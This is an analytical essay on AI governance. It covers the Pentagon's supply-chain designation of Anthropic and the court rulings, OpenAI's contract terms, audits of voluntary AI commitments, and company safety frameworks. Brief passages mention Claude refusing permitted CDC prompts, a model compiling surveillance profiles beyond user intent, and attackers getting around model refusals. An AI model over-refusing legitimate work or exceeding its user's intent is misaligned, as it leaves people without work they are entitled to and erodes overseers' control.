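President Trump announced on 27 February that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology, though the Defense Department and some others had six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and said that no military contractor could do business with it. An official had already told Axios that the government would make Anthropic "pay a price". Anthropic told the California court that it could lose billions of dollars of revenue in 2026 if the measures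 stood. The government was raising *C*, the cost of keeping a promise, in the condition *p* × *L* > *C*.

The formal designation rested on two laws, which Anthropic had to challenge in different courts, and it filed both cases on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin heard one in San Francisco, and a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, heard the other. The account below of the D.C. Circuit's ruling comes mainly from Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

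| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A 2010 provision on buying technology for national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026, for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the department, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Definition of the risk | An "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function |
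| Reason the judges found for the government's action | Punishing Anthropic for public criticism | Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the department thought essential |

The judges also disagreed about motive. Lin noted that the department had given Anthropic a top secret clearance while the two limits were in force. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "we are very close here". Officials later discussed cooperating on Anthropic's next model. Lin thought people who feared sabotage would not behave like this. The appeals judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

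The D.C. Circuit's reasoning is more worrying than its result for companies that want to set limits. Lin's ruling protects a company that the government punishes for speaking out, but the appeals court let the government exclude a company for the refusal itself. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words in the statute, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it covers only deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

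Both rulings stand for now. Lin's blocks the government-wide ban and the order against contractors (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026), while the appeals ruling keeps Claude out of the department's own supply chain. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had overturned three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

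### A limit that Anthropic could not check

Anthropic could not monitor compliance with the limits it was defending. According to Lin's order, the company could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had it. The government version of Claude scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The usage policy was "a purely contractual limit", and Anthropic would have had to learn of a breach from a contractor, a leak or the department itself.

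This weakness helped Anthropic in court. Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no means of doing so, and the government did not rebut that evidence in California. If Anthropic had been able to detect and stop forbidden uses, its limits would have been stronger, but this defence would have been harder to make. The appeals judges were still unconvinced, because Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department can't use the same model forever.

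Asking about military use was also risky. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's part in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the raid on Maduro. Michael treated the question as a sign that Anthropic might cut off its software. Anthropic called this a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the department that he had no objection to the use. But a supplier that cannot see how a customer uses its product can do little except ask, and other suppliers may now hesitate to do so.

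### OpenAI's agreement

Hours after Trump's announcement, Hegseth and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement in principle. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), published by OpenAI the next day, listed three "red lines" and included what the company called the relevant contract language. The Intercept (2026) reported that OpenAI added two surveillance clauses on 2 March, after widespread criticism that the first version was vague.

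| | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's published contract terms |
|---|---|---|
| General permission | All lawful uses except two | "all lawful purposes" |
| Surveillance | No mass domestic surveillance, even where the law allows it | 28 February: no "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, "as consistent with these authorities". 2 March: no intentional "domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals", including with purchased data |
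| Weapons | No fully autonomous weapons at present | The AI will not "independently direct autonomous weapons" where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control" |
| Other decisions | No separate limit | No high-stakes decisions that need a human's approval under the same rules |
| Means of checking | None of its own | OpenAI's safety software, on its cloud service, and OpenAI staff with security clearance |

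The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, similarly said in public that it had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons "without human involvement", according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. All three parties had rejected the same two things but could not all agree on a contract.

### What "lawful" and "surveillance" permit

Suppose an official buys the location records of a million phones from a data broker and asks a model which owners attended a protest. According to Amodei, the purchase needs no warrant. If no other law forbids the analysis, a contract that allows all lawful uses would permit it. Anthropic would forbid it as mass surveillance. Parnell and Amodei could both sincerely oppose "mass surveillance of Americans" and still disagree about this case, because Parnell was using the phrase for something already illegal.

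OpenAI's February wording would probably not have settled the matter. It banned "unconstrained" monitoring but measured this against existing legal authorities, so an official who followed the rules could say that the monitoring was constrained. The March clauses are much better because they mention commercially acquired information and, on the most natural reading, rule out the search. A determined lawyer could still argue that their opening words, "Consistent with applicable laws", mean they forbid only what the law forbids. But under the next clause, the department understands the limit to prohibit deliberate tracking, so that argument is weak.

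The word "intentionally" leaves a larger gap. Suppose the official is looking for a foreign spy in the same records and the model, working by itself, compiles profiles of thousands of Americans without anyone intending it. Anthropic warned of this danger during the negotiations, saying that Claude might end up "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended".

OpenAI's terms are stricter than Anthropic's in one respect. Anthropic objected to mass surveillance, so tracking one American might not breach its limit. OpenAI's March clauses cover the deliberate tracking of any "U.S. persons or nationals" and don't contain the word "mass". OpenAI also said that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use its services.

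### What "human control" permits

OpenAI's red line rules out any use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". The contract clause is narrower, because it applies only where a law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. The main policy, which the contract cites, is Directive 3000.09 of January 2023. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. If officers decide that setting a drone's search area counts as appropriate human judgment, the clause may not prevent the drone from choosing whom to attack inside that area, a use Anthropic would have refused to allow.

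The department can also rewrite its own directive. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports this, because it gives the directive's date in a sentence about testing weapons, but the sentence on human control mentions "Department policy" without a date.

OpenAI relies more on engineering than on this clause. It provides its models only through the cloud and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself. Cloud-only access rules out use in a drone that has lost its radio link, but perhaps not in one that keeps it. OpenAI also says that its classifiers, programs that flag forbidden uses, let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. The classifiers may well catch an obvious violation, but a request to summarize phone records may not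 show whose phones they are or how the government got the records.

*All Lawful Use*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that many observers suspected OpenAI's safeguards must have been weaker, since Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo, though he later apologised for its tone in Amodei (2026), *Where things stand with the Department of War*. The agreement's wording supports the suspicion on weapons, where the department conceded little beyond its existing rules, but supports it less on surveillance after 2 March. Lin's findings suggest another explanation, that officials objected more to Anthropic's public stand than to its terms. OpenAI said it did not know why Anthropic could not reach the same deal. It had asked the department to offer these terms to every laboratory, and it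 opposed the designation of Anthropic.

### Who should decide

The government mainly argued that elected authorities, and the officers who answer to them, should decide how the country fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote in April that such authority belonged to the president and the department, "not a tech company", according to MeriTalk, which covers government technology.

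There was also a practical argument that a commander needs to know a tool will work. The appeals judges took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. In a milder incident in 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, complained that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a vendor reserves control over lawful military uses.

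Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. He described the two limits as exclusions of whole categories of use, which the department knew about in advance, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. The department's evidence of a veto was an offer Anthropic made in December 2025. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said officials could call in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. Anthropic could see this as flexibility, but an officer who might have to call a company during an attack would see it as a veto.

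The democratic argument is strong against a company that decides case by case which military operations to support, but weaker against one that declines in advance to sell for a certain purpose. Thayer agrees that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin said that the department was free to choose another vendor. But if only one or two companies could supply a good enough model, their refusal would come closer to a veto, and the government would have better reason to object.

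"Elected authorities" also covers both Congress and the department. Congress writes the surveillance laws that Amodei called out of date. The department writes much of the policy on autonomous weapons and is also the customer, so when it asks for all lawful uses, it is partly asking suppliers to accept whatever rules it sets for itself. People who trust Congress and the courts to restrain the department will find that reasonable, but those who doubt that Congress and the courts can keep up with AI have a reason to want the supplier's limit as well, even if they don't think companies are wiser than legislators.

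### Principles, usage policies and contract clauses

The three companies used different instruments, and these bind different people.

| | Principle | Usage policy | Negotiated contract clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Google's 2018 list | Anthropic's terms for the department | OpenAI's surveillance clauses |
| Whose conduct it limits | The company's | The customer's | The customer's |
| Who can change it | The company alone | The company, subject to its contracts | Both parties together |
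| Who decides what it means | The company | The company at first, then possibly a court | The parties, then possibly a court |
| Penalty for a breach | Protest, resignations, loss of reputation | Loss of access to the model | Termination, possibly damages |

A usage policy becomes legally binding once a customer agrees to it, so Anthropic's limits were already contractual. They differed from OpenAI's mostly in origin, since Anthropic wrote them and the department later wanted them removed. A negotiated clause has the advantage that the customer has agreed to its exact wording, but the need for that agreement also tends to make it weaker.

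OpenAI says that it could terminate the contract if the department broke the terms. But it would then lose the revenue, and the department might declare it a threat to national security, as happened to the last supplier that fell out with the department. An ordinary business doesn't face that second risk when it ends a contract. OpenAI does, until the full D.C. Circuit or the Supreme Court rules otherwise, and this makes its threat to terminate less believable.

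A contract also does not stop the company from changing its mind, as Google did and as other companies have done with their safety frameworks. The Americans whom the surveillance clauses protect are not parties to OpenAI's agreement and would probably have no standing to enforce it. If OpenAI and the department agreed to delete those clauses, nobody else could prevent it, and the public might not find out unless OpenAI or the department published the change.

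## The 2023 White House commitments: scoring companies on their promises

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were not backed by a contract, but they were public, so outsiders could try to check whether the companies kept them. The most thorough attempt scored each of 16 companies out of 30. Like all such attempts, it was limited because outsiders mostly see what companies publish, which is a poor guide to what they do and a worse one to what they would have done without the promises.

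### Eight promises and nobody to check them

Seven companies made the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

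The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the full text of the eight commitments. Some name actions that somebody could check. For example, companies promised to reward outsiders who report flaws and to red-team new models, which means having their own staff and outside experts attack the models to find dangerous behaviour. Others are closer to principles, such as the promise to develop AI that helps with "society's greatest challenges".

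The White House appointed nobody to check on the companies and set no deadlines or penalties. The closest thing to monitoring was the sixth commitment, to publish a report on each significant new model, including its limitations and safety test results. Fortune (2023) pointed out on the day of the announcement that some promises included outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

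The administration presented the commitments as "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect. President Trump later rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the commitments.

The scope of the promises was also uncertain. Where the July text mentioned particular models, it covered only those "more powerful than the current industry frontier", giving GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier. If "current" meant July 2023, the promises would soon cover most serious new models. If it meant the day of a model's release, they would not cover a new model that only equalled the best available. For the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one, which better suited a company like Adobe that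 was not competing at the frontier.

### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies. The commitments didn't specify how much a company had to do, so the researchers first had to turn them into yes-or-no questions. They took 30 excerpts from the White House text, which they called indicators, and wrote criteria for meeting each one. Scoring every company on every indicator took 480 decisions, each worth one point or none.

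A company got a point only if its own public documents showed that it met the criteria. The researchers read material that the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as blog posts, technical reports and policies. They ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because a company decides what to publish and so controls its own score. They searched by hand and also used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search engine, a standard question about each company and indicator. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, such as OpenAI's o1 or Meta's Llama 3.3.

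The commitment on model weights shows how the researchers scored a promise. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Companies promised, among other things, a "robust insider threat detection program" consistent with the protection they gave their most valuable trade secrets. The researchers made this an indicator and required evidence that the company ran such a program for its models or AI services. Anthropic got the point because its safety policy indicated that it had an insider risk program. OpenAI and Google got nothing because the researchers found no clear evidence of a program covering their models. Meta had only stated an intention to set one up. IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce also got nothing because, although they sold related security services to customers, they had not clearly said that they protected their own models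 in this way.

The criterion leaves out whether the programme is robust and whether it matches the company's protection of trade secrets. Public documents could hardly establish either. A company that mentions a weak programme therefore scores higher than one that has a strong programme but doesn't mention it.

Two of the researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 75.6%. All four researchers then discussed the rest. They call the 75.6% substantial agreement, but if both scorers awarded points about as often as the final results did, the two would have agreed on half the items by chance. Kappa, which corrects for chance, would then be about 0.51, not far above the 0.42 for the three AI models that graded answers against OpenAI's Model Spec. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

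### The scores and what went into them

OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had joined only five months before the cut-off. Wang and colleagues give the mean score as 53.3% in the published paper's results section, 54% in its abstract and 52% in the summary on the publisher's web page.

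| Commitment | Indicators | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team models, with outside experts | 3 | 35% |
| Share information about risks with other companies and governments | 4 | 53% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | 3 | 17% or 23% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% |
| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | 4 | 92% |
| Report publicly on models' abilities, limits and risks | 7 | 64% |
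| Research societal risks, advance privacy and protect children | 4 | 55% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges and educate the public | 3 | 35% |

There are two average scores for protecting model weights because of Palantir. To the researchers' knowledge, the company was not developing frontier models and so had no such weights to protect. The paper's abstract gives an average of 17%, with 11 companies at zero, which is correct if Palantir scores zero. The tables in the longer version give Palantir full marks by default, which raises the average to 23% and leaves ten companies at zero. Neither zero nor full marks measures Palantir's security. Without Palantir, the average is 18%, so the finding that companies disclosed very little about protecting their weights still holds.

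The 92% score for recognising AI-generated content is less reliable. Half the companies got all four points by default because their flagship models did not produce audio or images. The other eight averaged 84%. Removing the points that companies got by default would lower the overall mean from 53% to about 50%.

Commitments with more indicators also count for more in the totals. Public reporting accounts for seven of the 30 points and model weight security for only three, so a company with no protection for its model weights could still score 90%. Counting the eight commitments equally lowers the mean score to 49%.

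The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with AI safety, took the top six places. They averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Membership itself accounts for part of this gap, because the researchers accepted it as evidence for two of the indicators on sharing information. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, for agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

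The commitment on societal risks illustrates the second doubt about principles, that people can endorse the same words and mean different things. It commits companies to "advancing privacy" and to "protecting children". Meta got a point for each, the second partly for its work with two child protection organisations. Wang and colleagues note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms nevertheless prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The same encryption keeps everyone's messages private. The White House had not said which aim should take priority, so a company could cite one to excuse itself from the other. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step that met a minimum standard, but they doubted whether such high-level commitments were meaningful.

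### Silent companies and talkative ones

All the evidence in the study came from the companies themselves, so the study is a form of monitoring, not verification. A zero does not show that a company broke its promise, because apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to publish what they did. Amazon, for example, scored zero for outside red-teaming, but in a January 2025 letter to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, it described working with other companies on red-teaming methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks (Amazon, 2025).

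A point also doesn't show that a company did something well, since a rushed test can earn the same point as a careful one. The AI policy publication Transformer reviewed the first year in *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The review repeated a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week, and a whistleblower's complaint that the company planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe.

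Reviewers can also reach different verdicts on the same scheme. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that OpenAI's scheme for rewarding people who report flaws excluded problems with its models. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for a scheme that covered such problems. Stein-Perlman also thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, because the wording was so loose that a scheme excluding many model problems would arguably comply. The 53% average therefore depends partly on how strict the researchers chose to be.

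Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may comply without saying so. They argue that companies making public commitments should have to disclose how they comply, and suggest that each publish a report six months after signing on what it did about each promise. They also want commitments to specify what evidence would suffice, and to suit the company's part in the industry, which would have avoided the trouble over Palantir. They cite as a model a web page where Anthropic lists its commitments beside the actions it has taken. They accept that revealing too much about how weights are protected could weaken that protection. But at least one company met each of the indicators on weights, so they think others could disclose more without harm.

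A duty to disclose would be a considerable improvement, because anyone could see that a company that stayed silent had breached it. Companies could still exaggerate, so the researchers also want disclosures that outsiders can verify. For model weights, a confidential inspection would probably work better than a public report, and the outside auditors in the September 2026 accord might be able to carry one out.

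### The election accord

The Brennan Center had asked Amazon for that letter for its own review, which mainly concerned a different set of promises. At the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections, such as fake recordings of candidates, according to CyberScoop. The number of signatories later reached 27. They made eight commitments, some very cautiously worded. In the summary on the Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, companies are "seeking to detect" such content, which a company can do without finding any. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* suggests that the vagueness probably helped attract such a varied group of companies. Whittlestone and colleagues had described the same trade-off between wide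 agreement and practical guidance.

The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) drew on three occasions when companies could report their progress. Senator Mark Warner wrote to them in May 2024, updates appeared on the accord's website that September, and the Brennan Center made its own request in December. The reviewers rated each company on each commitment as having met it, partly met it, or not met it. They left out commitments that could not reasonably apply, so Arm, which designs processors, was not rated on whether it had a policy on election content. This is better than giving a company points by default.

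About 85% of the companies replied to the senator, but fewer than half sent an update to the website or answered the Brennan Center. Across the three occasions, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. Many answers were vague or irrelevant. The social media company X wrote that its safety teams "remain alert" to manipulation, but did not describe what they did. Amazon's letter described its AI work in four paragraphs without mentioning elections.

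The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains the method and shows how much the ratings depended on what companies wrote. The reviewers took every claim as true. About two-thirds of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had sent no report, and the rest to companies whose reports skipped a commitment. None of these ratings were based on evidence that a company had broken a commitment. Google's rating for educating the public differed between two documents. In its website update, Google wrote generally about supporting media literacy, and the reviewers rated the commitment as partly met. In its letter to Warner, it listed information panels and a €25 million contribution, and they rated the commitment as met.

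The Brennan Center concluded that the accord had let many companies gain goodwill by signing without accounting for what they did afterward. It proposed that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits, supervised by outside experts. An auditor paid from the fund would have less reason to please any one company, though the audits would still depend on the companies granting access.

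### Whether the promises changed anything

Even a perfect audit would show only whether a company did what it promised. Judging whether the promise had any effect also requires knowing what the company would have done without it.

Wang and colleagues gave some companies points for work that began before the commitments existed. Their standard search question covered everything since the start of 2023, six months before the first companies signed. Meta got two points for a climate partnership and an education programme it had described in 2022, and Salesforce got its point on protecting children for a role dating from 2019. All 16 companies got the point for reporting what their models can do, which they have a commercial reason to advertise. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the September group. The researchers suspect that the earlier group's business practices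 already suited the commitments better.

Good outcomes don't show that voluntary commitments worked either. *Why AI Did Not Upend the Super Year of Elections* (Frazier, 2025) gives AI companies and public policy some of the credit for safeguarding the 2024 elections. The Brennan Center agrees that there is no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the result of any major election. But the outcome could have been the same if people had overestimated the danger, or if companies had protected their reputations without signing anything.

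To measure the effect of a pledge, researchers need companies that did not sign, for comparison, and a record of results that the signatories do not control. They had both for the American chemical industry, whose main trade association began a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) describe it as a response to the Bhopal disaster of 1984, in which gas from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes of practice in areas such as pollution and plant safety. In its early years the programme had no outside certification and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

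In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared toxic emissions from members' and non-members' plants between 1987 and 1996. They used a federal register to which plants had to report their emissions by law, so they didn't have to rely on the association's account of its own success. After allowing for differences in plants' size and type of business, they found that members improved more slowly than non-members. They concluded that effective self-regulation is "difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

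This result depends on the comparison with non-members. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox said the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and greater efficiency. A reviewer who looked only at members could have seen pollution falling and credited Responsible Care. A reviewer of AI commitments who looks only at signatories can make the same mistake.

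One explanation for the poor result is free riding. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) lists it among the main obstacles to self-regulation. A chemical company that joined and did nothing still benefited from the programme's reputation, while its pollution partly damaged the reputation of other firms. Joining can therefore appeal most to companies with the most to hide. This also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because members and non-members may have differed in ways the researchers could not measure. Non-members may also have cleaned up partly because the programme raised public expectations, which would make it look less effective than it was. But economists who later re-examined the question found no evidence that joining reduced pollution. In several versions of their analysis, members' air pollution, adjusted for toxicity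 and output, rose by 7–9% relative to non-members'.

The industry replied to Lenox in 2002 that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox's data ended too early to test these changes. The later economists warned about programmes without certification or penalties, which leaves open whether certification would have helped. It might catch members that do nothing at all, but certifying a management system only confirms that a company has procedures, so someone still has to measure whether the plant pollutes less.

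AI has no equivalent of the emissions register, and so many leading American developers signed in 2023 that there are few non-signatories to compare them with. Researchers could instead compare each company before and after it signed, if they had dated records of its earlier testing and security. Wang and colleagues propose a report six months after signing. This comparison would also need a second report, from the day of signing, listing what the company was already doing.

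## Company safety frameworks: from the Seoul pledge to California law

The companies that signed the White House commitments in 2023 did not have to publish a plan for keeping them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, nine of them White House signatories, each promised to publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do when a model has them. Since January 2026 California has been able to fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but companies can rewrite their frameworks, and several have.

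### What the companies promised at Seoul

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. The signatories included most of the leading American developers, as well as Mistral in France, Samsung and Naver in South Korea, and Zhipu in China. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, which gave the companies until the next AI summit, held in France on 10 and 11 February 2025, to publish their safety frameworks.

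Each framework had to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them, and explain how the company would keep risks below those thresholds. Companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not do so. The text also said that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold.

Another sentence weakened these promises by allowing the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve if the companies publicly explained why. Those paragraphs include the promises about thresholds and the promise not to deploy. A company could therefore argue that it may drop even the promise not to deploy if it gives its reasons. Critics could answer that a company may change its methods for keeping risks below a threshold but must still keep them there.

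Many signatories missed the deadline. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, found that ten of the sixteen had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-, and gave six companies an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, cites a tracker that lists six companies as fully compliant, four as partly compliant and six as falling short of the promise. But full compliance meant only that a framework had all the required parts. The Midas Project found the risk thresholds vague at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

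METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, indicates which companies fell short. Soon after the deadline, Inflection, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published no framework. IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and xAI had published a draft. Outsiders could check this quickly because the companies had promised to publish a document by a set date.

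### From threshold to safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for several dangerous capabilities, including help with making biological weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold when it gives "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice (someone with a basic technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Assistance is "counterfactual" if it lets the novice do more than they could have done with the tools available in 2021, so a model that only repeated what a search engine could find that year would not count.

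OpenAI then tests for the capability. Automated questions cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include laboratory troubleshooting. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, because an attacker may get around refusals. A score above a preset level suggests that the model has reached the threshold. OpenAI can also commission slower studies, such as laboratory trials. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results and judges whether the model has reached the threshold.

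If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI must protect it against theft and misuse before releasing it. OpenAI might train the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor what users do, or offer some abilities only to people it trusts. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether these measures "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. At a higher threshold, "Critical", the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

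This is much more specific than a principle that AI should be safe, but somebody still has to decide what counts as "meaningful" assistance and "sufficient" protection, and tests may not settle that. Anthropic (2026) explained in February that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either, because knowing the answers is different from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and companies have more powerful models by the time such trials end. Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution.

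### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

A framework helps outsiders only if the company publishes what its tests found. On 25 March 2025, Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, available to the public without publishing a safety report. A short report followed about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul promises.

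Google said the March version was "experimental" and that it would publish full documentation when the model became generally available. It also said it had tested the model for safety before release and was meeting its public commitments. The parliamentarians wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it.

Their definition suits the purpose of the commitments better, because a dangerous model can do the same damage whatever the company calls it. But the Seoul text doesn't define deployment, and though it asks companies to report publicly on what their models can do, it doesn't say when. One more sentence, for example requiring companies to publish the report on the day the public gets access, would have prevented the dispute. If Google had refused that rule, outsiders would have learned that it objected to the duty itself as well as to the definition of deployment.

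### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to say "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism because it seemed to let the least careful company set the standard for the rest.

OpenAI attached conditions, which its *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also lists. It would first have to confirm rigorously that the rival had released such a model. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

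The argument for the clause is that safeguards on one product achieve less once people can get the same help elsewhere. If anyone could download a model without safeguards that explained how to make a pathogen, OpenAI's refusal to explain it would mostly inconvenience legitimate biologists. The argument is stronger for knowledge, which a person needs to get only once, than for a service such as automated hacking, where each additional supplier may increase the number of attacks.

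The last condition also prevents two companies from weakening their safeguards step by step in response to each other. Suppose companies A and B both adopt the clause, and A has the stronger safeguards. A may weaken its safeguards, but they must stay stronger than B's. B can't use the clause to weaken its own, since they are already below A's. But if a third company had no safeguards, A could weaken its own almost completely and still meet the condition. OpenAI would then be relying on its own judgment that overall risk had not increased, and a company losing customers to a rival is poorly placed to make that judgment.

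### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. PC Gamer quotes the original version as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. The promise did not depend on what other companies did.

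Anthropic replaced it on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of July 2026, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The company says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer has a significant lead |
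| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its own safeguards match or exceed theirs |
| A competitor has adopted a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several companies are close together and some are careless | No specific promise to delay |

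The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out, and it describes the situation that worries people most. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy does not cover. It also admits that it will often be unable to tell whether a listed situation applies, because it would need to know about its competitors' unreleased models. Outsiders would find that even harder to check.

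Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, so crossing one had done little to persuade governments or other companies to act. American politics had turned against regulation. Some of the strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a report from the research organisation RAND, which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace of AI development and it would lose the chance to do safety research on the best models.

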